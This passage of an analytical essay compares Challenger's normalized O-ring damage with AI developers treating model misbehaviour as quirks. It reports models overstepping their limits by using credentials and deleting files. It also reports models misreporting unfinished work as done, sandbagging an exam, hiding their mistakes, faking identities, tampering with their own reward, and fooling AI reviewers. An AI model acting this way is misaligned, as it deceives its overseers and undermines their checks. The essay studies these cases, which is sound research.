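The last row applies to *Challenger*'s launch on 28 January 1986, when the joints were 22°F colder than on any earlier flight. No comparable flight existed, so there was no bound, and the 50% is only the assumption that Laplace's rule starts from, not an estimate of *Challenger*'s odds. Judging the risk at that temperature required an understanding of how the seal worked. Thiokol had some relevant evidence, including its bench test in which cold rubber failed to follow the metal.

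A difference between flights justifies dividing up the record only if there is some reason to think it affects the risk. Otherwise, since every flight differs from every other in some respect, a determined sceptic could always find a description under which the next flight is unprecedented. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly could explain why a stiff ring might not seal. No comparable explanation connects the seal with the commander's name. Deciding which flights are alike therefore takes engineering judgment, and the formulas cannot replace it.

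The assumption fails more often for AI models, because developers try to make each release more capable than the last. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe. If each release counts as one trial, the upper bound on the chance that the next release causes a catastrophe is about 26%, and Laplace's estimate is about 8%. The developer could answer that people have had a million conversations with its latest model without a catastrophe, which would give an upper bound of about 3 in a million per conversation.

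The smaller figure is reasonable for the same model doing the same sort of work, but it is a poor guide to a successor that can work for days without supervision or has access to a company's passwords. The conversations are also not independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a rare situation that triggers a fault can trigger it in every copy at once. A clean record in tests is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it. Attackers also adapt, and a defence that has survived a year of amateur attempts has not yet been tested against a skilled one.

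Barkett and colleagues recommend that laboratories treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and gather fresh evidence of safety for each generation. The calculation supports this, though much of a familiar model's record can still apply to a small update with the same tools and users.

### How people respond to a lucky escape

The arithmetic shows how much past success should reassure a careful reasoner. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, studied how much it actually reassures people, particularly after near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, wholly or partly by luck. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards.

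In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle for payoffs, with estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged. All the students received the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley argued that the near misses had lowered the risk these students felt, but not the risk they could calculate from the data.

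Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can lead people to take more or less risk, depending on how they interpret it. They used three scenarios: a household facing a hurricane, a cruise, and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions.

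Dillon calls this a resilient near miss, because the escape makes the system look robust. In a vulnerable near miss, people focus on the harm that almost happened and take more precautions. Dillon points out in *Close encounters* that every near miss is open to some interpretation, and the same hurricane that weakened just before landfall can be read as either kind.

A vulnerable near miss makes people more careful than a resilient one does, but according to Sandman's summary of the research, only about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss. Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) found the same pattern in a hurricane scenario. Participants who learned of an earlier near miss without harmful consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who learned of one with salient harm or of none at all. A vivid account of a close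 call may therefore remove false comfort without making people more careful than if they had heard nothing.

The 2015 experiment also tested why this happens. Participants' general appetite for risk was similar across the groups, but those who had read about a harmless near miss were more optimistic, which accounted for at least part of the difference in their choices. Dillon elsewhere attributes the effect to a weaker sense of danger, and doubts that people revise their estimate of how likely the event is. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, repeating the official probability to a complacent audience may not help much.

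Expertise does not seem to protect people either. A 2011 study by the same researchers, described in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, included members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, participants who had experienced a near miss in the study bought less flood insurance, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

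These follow-ups repeat the finding with new participants and scenarios, but Dillon and Tinsley co-wrote all of them, so they are not independent replications. Evidence from other researchers is more mixed. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports a study that found outcome bias in pilots, the habit of judging a decision by its outcome. The pilots viewed decisions that led to a close call much as they viewed decisions that ended well, which supports Dillon and Tinsley's account.

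Research on farmers gives less support. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a paper on agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier studies of farmers. Several found that farmers became more averse to risk after a near miss, while others found that they came to see severe injury as less likely and felt more in control. Some evidence also suggests that any gain in caution fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a similar pattern in a field study and two laboratory experiments. People's concern after a failed terrorist attack was high at first but fell with time, partly because they came to believe that the attack had not been so close to succeeding. A near miss that alarms an organisation at first may therefore reassure it a few years later.

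Organisations may also be better at learning from near misses than individuals answering a questionnaire. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley which found that airlines do learn from near misses, if imperfectly. Airlines, unlike participants in an experiment, have staff whose job is to investigate near misses. Dillon treats group decisions as an open question, and asks which interpretation a group would adopt if some members had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. The engineers and managers on the *Challenger* teleconference were roughly in that position. Boisjoly took the black grease from flight 51-C as a sign that the joint had nearly failed, while others focused on the fact that it had held.

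### When a near miss is good news

The experiments are of limited help in telling drift from justified learning. In the simulation, both groups had the same data on failures, so the students who took more risks after reading about near misses were probably making a mistake. NASA had no table of odds. It was trying to learn how dangerous a burned O-ring was, and it was relevant that burned rings kept sealing.

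Sandman explains that how people should interpret near misses depends on whether they already know roughly what share turn into accidents. If they do, more near misses mean more danger, and each one is a warning. If they don't, each near miss that ends without an accident is a reason to lower their estimate of that share. A worker who has "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times can rationally conclude that the tank is hard to explode. Sandman suspects that safety professionals usually think in the first way and everyone else in the second, although he says he has found no study that tests this.

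In practice people have to estimate two quantities at once. The risk from a burned O-ring was the share of flights on which a ring burned, multiplied by the share of those flights on which the burning led to disaster. Each safe return after damage was a reason to lower the estimate of how often burning led to disaster. But damage was also becoming more frequent. Before NASA introduced the stronger leak check on the field joints, one flight in eight had field-joint damage. Afterwards it was six in 15. If damage was still as likely to lead to disaster, the risk from this source had more than tripled, even though the record of safe flights kept growing.

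With so few flights, a rise that large would happen by chance about one time in five. But NASA knew that stronger leak checks blew more holes in the putty, so it did not have to rely on statistics. A developer can make the same calculation about an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. If users always recover the files, the developer has a reason to think such errors can usually be fixed, but the total risk can still go up if each new model makes the error more often or on more important files.

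Counting near misses also requires people to report them. Madsen and his colleagues examined anomalies from two decades of uncrewed NASA flights and found that near misses were less likely to be recorded when the agency's safety climate was weak, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Reporting improved when NASA emphasised safety over its other goals. A fall in reported near misses can therefore mean that a system has become safer or that people have stopped reporting them, and an organisation should find out which before it relaxes a standard because reports have fallen.

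### The marks of drift

Four signs can help an outsider judge whether an organisation has drifted or learned, though none is decisive. The O-ring decisions show where each sign works and where it fails.

One sign of drift is that the organisation changed its standard without recording the change. A hospital that writes down which fields doctors may leave blank, why, and until when can later reverse that decision. If it writes nothing down, the next group of doctors learns that the form is optional. Comparing each new anomaly with the original standard, as well as with the last exception, shows how far the standard has moved in total. NASA formally waived the fail-safe rule, but no document set out how far it had moved from the original design.

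A written record does not make a change justified, however. NASA granted its waiver after tests that had made the joint look more dangerous.

Relying on success as the only new evidence is also suspicious. In early 1984, Thiokol had an erosion calculation and a laboratory test as well. The margin was thin, but this was an attempt to understand the damage, and it is the best argument for calling that decision learning. The argument became much weaker in 1985, when Mulloy kept the calculated limit although the damage on flight 51-B had exceeded it. Good results had helped to relax the limit, and an organisation that is learning should also let a bad result change its mind, but this one was given a separate explanation.

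Changed conditions are probably the most useful sign, because an outsider can often check them without knowing what anyone believed. Past success supports a relaxed standard only for cases like the past ones, and the cold and the stronger leak check both changed the conditions. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a rule written for a chatbot that is still applied to an agent with access to live systems.

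The last sign is a shift in the burden of proof, like the one on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Such a shift is sometimes reasonable. After decades of safe use, it makes sense to ask someone who wants to ban a common medicine for evidence of harm. But somebody should decide to make the shift and be able to say why, and nobody at Thiokol did.

By these signs, the decision to fly in early 1984 looks like weak but honest engineering, apart from the rule that NASA had already waived, while the January 1986 decision shows almost every sign. Vaughan's account is more uniform, with one process running through the whole history. An observer could have noticed most of the signs before the accident, but judging them took technical knowledge that few people outside Marshall and Thiokol had. For AI laboratories, Barkett and colleagues suggest also looking at whether companies revise their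 safety policies after new findings or after a competitor's move.

### Complacency, normal accidents and drift into failure

Vaughan's concept is often confused with three others. They overlap, but they locate the trouble in different places, and so they suggest different remedies.

Complacency is a loss of vigilance, and it can occur without a departure from any standard. According to Georgetown University's notice about the airline study, success leads to complacency because decision makers settle into established routines and "reduce organizational search activities aimed at identifying further system improvements". An airline that follows every rule but stops looking for weaknesses after ten years without an accident is complacent, but it has not normalized deviance. By contrast, the engineers who dealt with the O-rings never stopped studying the joint and still came to accept the damage.

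Perrow's theory of normal accidents, from his 1984 book, concerns the design of technology. Some systems are so complex that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and some of these are also tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, however well people manage them. He called these accidents normal because they are inevitable, not because people had grown used to them. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. He thought society should consider radically redesigning or giving up systems of this kind if they could cause a catastrophe.

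Perrow's model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave the operators confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor because their training had covered the anomalies their instructors expected, but not this combination. Perrow's theory explains the accident without assuming that anyone had lowered a standard. Barkett and colleagues think normalization also contributed, since the plant's staff had for years handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds. Both explanations may be true. *Challenger* fits Perrow's theory much less well, because a single part failed in a way that engineers had been discussing for years.

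Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes a slower process. As Barkett and colleagues summarise it, an organisation under constant competitive pressure moves towards the edge of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. This is broader than drift in the sense of a loosened standard, because an organisation can also move towards the edge by running faster or cheaper within its existing rules.

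The Boeing 737 MAX is a better example of Dekker's theory than of Vaughan's. Boeing wanted to match a new Airbus without designing a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the old 737 and added MCAS, a program that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded its authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

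Barkett and colleagues count this as normalized deviance. But before the first crash, Boeing had no series of MCAS failures that had done no harm, and so nothing like the burned rings that came back from orbit. It had a series of design changes that each seemed small. (The decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash is another matter.)

The distinction affects what to look for in an AI company. Suppose a developer gives its agents a little more access to its computers every few months, and the agents always behave well. Someone looking for normalized deviance would find nothing, because there is no misbehaviour to excuse, but Dekker's theory would still give reason to worry. Vaughan's concept applies when the agents have misbehaved and the developer knows it and has to decide what the misbehaviour means.

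## Calling misbehaviour a quirk of the model's character

The quirk explanation reassures a developer that the persona is only a little odd. NASA's blow-hole explanation of the O-ring damage was similar. It was probably right about where the damage came from, but it still misled people about how bad the damage could get. The quirk explanation could mislead developers in the same way.

### Who offers it, and in what words

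People use the friendliest words for harmless habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and that the goblins were a "delightful or annoying quirk" depending on whom one asked. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) ended with "Keep AI weird, I say."

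Developers also describe more serious misbehaviour as a matter of temperament. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, notes that Anthropic uses the word "overeagerness" for models that use credentials they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish a hard task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 attributes most such conduct to the same trait. The word makes the model sound like a keen new employee and the problem sound like one of manner. Greenblatt also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. He attributes the gap partly to his own unusual use of the models and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and experience, and he thinks commercial incentives may have contributed.

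OpenAI gave a careful version of the explanation in September 2026, in one of six reports on misbehaviour published together. According to a Russian summary, Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, OpenAI found 27 cases in which a research model in training had added stray instructions to its own working summaries. In one of them, the model wrote that it need not obey corporations or governments, and could decide for itself when to refuse users or apologise. It then continued its task without following the instruction. OpenAI said that such cases were rare and came from a separate training run whose results did not go into the final model, and that it had since fixed the fault in how the model wrote summaries. This account may be true, and it presents the behaviour as strange, rare, without consequences and repaired.

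The closest thing to outright dismissal is a second-hand report in the online discussion *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. A participant who has studied how models think about graders said that in a surprising number of conversations across laboratories, people had asked why reward seeking was even bad.

It would therefore be an overstatement to say that developers dismiss misbehaviour as personality. OpenAI published those six reports voluntarily. It also said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after its own incidents. Rehberger's charge of normalized deviance,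 which Willison endorsed, was not about personas.

Nobody quoted here defends the whole quirk explanation. Different people hold different pieces of it, and put together they make this argument:

1. The misbehaviour comes from a character or style that the model picked up in training.
2. It is local, and it serves no lasting aim.
3. Local faults without an aim do not add up to a disaster.
4. The developer can therefore patch the fault or leave it alone.

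### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

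The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI looked again. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of this, but the habit was growing from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the model's training. It used its programming agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same training task with and without a creature word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher, which nobody had intended.

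OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was working under the Nerdy instructions. But as goblins became more common in those samples during training, they also became more common in samples without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a loop that could spread it further. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and some of its answers become training examples in a later round. When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

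OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, quoted by Engadget, never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

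The goblins did come from a learned style, as the quirk explanation holds. But stopping at that explanation would have missed the cause, which was a scoring rule that favoured something its designers had not noticed. A third of the goblins also appeared outside the Nerdy personality, and retiring that personality did not end the habit, since it had already got into the next model's training data.

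OpenAI's evidence for the transfer is incomplete, because two rates that rise together in one training run may have a common cause, such as another reward that also favoured creatures. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would have settled whether they did, but OpenAI reported none.

The goblin case is also a limited guide to cheating. Mentioning goblins doesn't harm the user or benefit the model, so the model has no reason to hide it, and a simple program can count the mentions. Cheating earns a reward only if the grader misses it, so training favours the cheats that are hardest to detect. Training experiments are needed to show whether rewarded cheating spreads as the goblins apparently did. But OpenAI took several months to trace a habit that any user could see, and would presumably take longer to trace one that users can't see.

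The goblins were not a case of normalized deviance either, because OpenAI had no standard for how often a model should mention them and so could not have relaxed one.

### Conduct that goes against the character

Talk of goblins fits a nerdy persona, but much of the worse misbehaviour doesn't fit the model's persona at all. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be honest, yet one of them invented false identities to win the trust of a software project's maintainers during a British government test for which its hacking restrictions had been removed. Newsday reported that the deception had "emerged as a byproduct" of a difficult task.

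The online post *We need to RL less* interprets the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models similarly. It argues that the drive to complete the task was stronger than everything the companies had trained in to restrain it, including the character they had described for the model. The participant who reported the conversations about reward seeking has a similar best guess, that reward-centred motives are one place where differences in character training "really get overpowered".

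If this is right, such conduct comes from another product of training that has overridden the persona. Greenblatt saw a small sign of this gap. When Opus 4.5 stopped early and claimed to have finished, he could typically ask whether it had completed the full instructions, and it would say at once that it had not. He counts this partly in the model's favour, because it did not lie when asked. But it also suggests that the model may have known at some level that it was leaving work undone. He suggests the model as a whole may be more misaligned than its persona.

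The 2026 essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers a detailed guess at how this could happen. Its writer, who is comparatively optimistic about alignment, wrote it because he was puzzled that reward hacking persisted. A model in training might run out of honest ideas for a programming task. It could tell the user that it is stuck, but many training environments may have no simulated user to tell. Only further attempts can then earn a reward, so after enough rounds the model learns never to stop.

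A careful developer would add environments that reward the model for giving up on impossible tasks, such as editing a file that does not exist. That kind of problem shows up within a few steps. Unless some environments also contain problems that emerge only after ten million tokens of work (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the model may learn that giving up is rewarded only early in a task. These environments also come from many suppliers, who probably disagree about what a user would accept. If the model can find no consistent rule about when to consult the user, the safest habit is to keep working without asking.

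The writer says he has no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent. His guess that they are would explain why some people report constant cheating from models that give others no trouble, since their work may resemble different training environments. The guess also partly fits the quirk explanation, because the model isn't seeking power and its persistence is more like an addict's. But a habit of never stopping is hardly local, because the model would take it into every long task, and developers are now selling agents to do long tasks.

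### Greenblatt and the laboratory researcher

Greenblatt's 2026 post on current models led to an unusually direct exchange about whether models have an aim when they behave this way. He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other things. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests, and it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its output. Greenblatt wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like these models "pathologically dishonest", though he added that the comparison has limits. He also acknowledged that he gives the models unusually hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods.

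He suspects the models have a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training", most of them closer to subconscious drives than to anything the model deliberately pursues. He does not claim that they have a hidden plan, but he thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

A researcher at an AI laboratory, who counted himself among the people who call current models "pretty aligned", replied with a list of things that current models do not do:

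- They do not work out how their training operates in order to game it.
- They do not pursue malign goals consistently across many situations.
- They do not scheme, which he defined as strategically subverting their training, audits or other oversight.
- They do not take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, and generally admit them if someone asks.
- They do not try to influence the world beyond the task in front of them.

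He wrote that a few years earlier some of this had seemed plausible for models as capable as today's, so its absence is good news. He complained that people treat every new fault as bad news about alignment and never count the faults that fail to appear. In his view, the misbehaviour Greenblatt described comes from "learned heuristics" rather than strategy, which makes it easier to detect and less likely to do harm beyond making the models less useful for certain tasks.

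This is the best defence of the quirk explanation that anyone at a laboratory has offered in these exchanges, but its author said he did not believe that this kind of misalignment was "not a big deal". He worried that developers would fail to make models good at work that is hard to check, such as alignment research, and would then rely on them for it. He later added that he had probably underestimated the behaviour's importance before reading a draft of Greenblatt's post.

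Greenblatt agreed with much of the list. The absence of scheming changed his views only a little, because he thinks he would have given it only about a 2% chance in models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He was less sure that no model had gamed its training, since some OpenAI models had fairly consistently reasoned about their graders. He also said he had wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously hacked their rewards, because he thought it would be easy to train the habit away. Overall, he now thinks that misalignment is somewhat easier to prevent at a given level of capability than he had believed, and that companies are handling it worse than he had expected.

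That admission is more relevant to normalization than the dispute over scheming. A well-informed outsider assumed that no developer would ship a model that plainly cheated, and developers shipped several. His assumption was not the companies' own standard, however, so these releases do not show that they lowered theirs.

One case tested the researcher's list. Anthropic had disclosed that early versions of Mythos Preview very rarely took steps to conceal what they had done wrong, and that it had seen no clear cases in the final version. The researcher called this "a terrifying thing to read in a system card". He thought it very unlikely that the final version had simply become better at hiding. He wanted to see whether the behaviour recurred in later models, or to understand what had caused it, before he drew large conclusions. That is a reasonable way to treat a rare event in an unfinished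 model, but it depends on someone keeping count from one model to the next.

Both men agreed that today's models have no lasting malign aim, but disagreed about how reassuring that is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "gray area" between unintentional harm and lasting harmful goals, and the quirk explanation leaves too little room for it. In one test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model taking a chemistry exam saw a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and decided to answer only some of the questions correctly. The plan covered only that exam, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the score. CSIS notes that researchers staged these situations on purpose, but still considers them early warnings that nobody should dismiss as sandbox studies.

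*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A goblin is a reflex, a repeat of something that once scored well. A model that explores an unfamiliar computer until it finds the grader's answers looks more like pursuit, because the method is new each time. Neither requires a lasting aim. But a developer can list reflexes and remove them one by one, which isn't possible for methods the model hasn't invented yet.

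### Failure without an aim

Suppose that the faults really are aimless. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether capable models fail in a consistent direction or simply fail erratically. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025, and used a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers are scattered over several options, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when every mistake is the same and 1 when none of the error is systematic.

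Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more erratic.

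Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter result was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predicted that AI would sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The blog version of their paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

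Critics first objected that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.04. The larger model's incoherence is 80% against the smaller one's 50%, although its bias and variance are both lower. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM makes the same point with a model whose variance is a thousandth and whose bias is a millionth. It would score as extremely incoherent, but this would not show that it could not pursue a goal. He also found the evidence on how incoherence changes with model size mixed at best. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

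A member of the research team replied that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured. The current version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and the blog version now calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the extra scatter might come from the questions, whichever model answers them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

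In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026), who has worked in research risk and compliance at Harvard for over 20 years, is more concerned with what policymakers might do with the result. She argues that the paper measures whether a model's answers agree with one another and with an answer key, but most real work has no answer key. She uses "epistemic drift" for a kind of failure between the paper's two, in which a model passes its checks while its output moves steadily away from reality. The term refers to the model's output, not a developer's standards.

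Her evidence for epistemic drift is thin. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. But she attributes those failures to a clearance process that checked only whether a device resembled an approved one, which shows that the initial checks were weak, not that the models got worse. She also founded a company with a method for detecting epistemic drift, so she has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Her criticism of the paper's reach holds up without the example.

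Hägele and colleagues count badly specified rewards as a source of bias, and believe that their own tasks had no serious problem with them. They worry that where rewards are poorly specified, this bias would come to dominate as models improve, and they conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important. Reward hacking is a consistent failure caused by unsound scoring, whereas the paper measures erratic failure on tasks with sound scoring, so a developer could not use it to dismiss cheating as random clumsiness.

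Even if a model's faults are truly erratic, comparing them to industrial accidents is not reassuring. *Challenger* was an industrial accident caused by an O-ring failure, with no intent behind it. O-ring damage had appeared on some earlier flights but not others, which made the warning harder to recognise. A rare fault also becomes likely over enough tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an irreversible mistake on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 tasks is about 63%.

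Averaging many answers makes a model less erratic. In one test, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. But averaging doesn't help when a model deletes files, because the files are already gone after the first attempt.

An AI that fails erratically and can't hold on to a goal would struggle to carry out a long, concealed plan against its developer. Yet incoherence may only slow such an AI down. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 and co-wrote the later paper, suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. By that formula, a model ten times as capable as its predecessor and half as coherent would still be five times as effective.

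Small faults can also add up because they bias the work in the same direction. Nearly all the faults Greenblatt describes make the work look better than it is. When he had other AIs review the work, they sometimes believed the write-ups' claims of achievements that were not real, even when he had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less. If a laboratory relies on such models to check one another's safety research, the whole body of work can become unreliable even if no single fault is serious.

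### Patching the fault or leaving it

The goblin case shows two ways of fixing a fault. The instruction in Codex told an already trained model to avoid certain words, but the tendency remained in its weights, so a user could bring the goblins back with one command. The change to the rewards and training data was meant to stop later models from acquiring the habit. A developer that considers a fault a quirk has a reason to add an instruction but little reason to spend months changing the training.

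*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that developers can fix the underlying cause of bad behaviour, which it considers "largely a data problem" in 2026. It suggests that four to ten people with an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of a company's training environments could probably find the cause within a month or two. This is encouraging for the view that developers can patch such faults, but it requires them to treat misbehaviour as a sign of something wrong in the training as a whole. The piece also points out that leaky environments are easy to build by accident. When OpenAI audited part of a well-known programming benchmark, it found that 18.8% of the tasks it checked had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. A model trained on such tasks could do well by finding the tests.

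Greenblatt tried the shallower kind of repair on his own projects, using tailored instructions and separate AI reviewers. He estimates that this resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described will be much less of a problem within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. He expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is, because nobody can reliably reward good answers to them.

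He also gives a reason to be wary of a successful patch. Companies prefer training methods that produce models which behave well in use. A model may behave well there because it has stopped cheating, or because it still games its training but hides the habit everywhere else. A developer that judges a repair only by whether complaints have stopped cannot tell these cases apart, so a scheming model would also pass.

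Leaving the fault alone is easiest to defend when it has cost little. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes a collection of more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in real use, the worst of which caused losses of thousands of dollars. The post attributes these small losses to the modest work people currently give the models. If so, losses will grow as people give the models more substantial work.

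Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that pursue whatever earned them success in training. People would probably notice such a model's misbehaviour early, which makes it less dangerous than one that hides from the start. But according to the post, the misbehaviour "might never be incriminating enough to substantially increase caution". Each incident could have its own plausible explanation, as each burned O-ring did.

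## Experiments on whether cheating leads to worse conduct

Hot gas caused both the O-ring damage that NASA accepted and the leak that destroyed *Challenger*, so the damage was a sign of the danger. An AI model's cheating on a coding test could be a similar sign if the training that produces it also produces lying or sabotage in more important work. Or, according to the quirk explanation, it could be a separate habit that doesn't spread to other tasks.

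Researchers can test this more directly than NASA could. They train two copies of the same model, reward cheating in only one, and then give both copies tests unrelated to the cheating. If the cheating copy lies or sabotages more, the training caused the difference. The researchers call what they measure "misalignment", which covers anything from overstating finished work to giving murderous advice. Much of the disagreement about the results is about which of these behaviours a test counted.

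### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which a model went through a series of training environments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In the first, it could win reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. At the end, it got access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. Anthropic never trained the model to change that code, but the model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change the code in 100,000 trials.

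The rate was only about 0.14%, but chance does not explain the difference from the helpful model. That model had no such cases in 100,000 trials, so by the formula used above for the shuttle flights, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.003%, roughly 45 times lower.

Anthropic then trained the model to stop flattering users, which greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic acknowledged that the experiment was artificial, since the company had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private scratchpad for making plans. It claimed only that such a progression was possible in principle.

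In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much larger effect, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active when the model read quotations from war criminals, fictional villains and similar figures.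 Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

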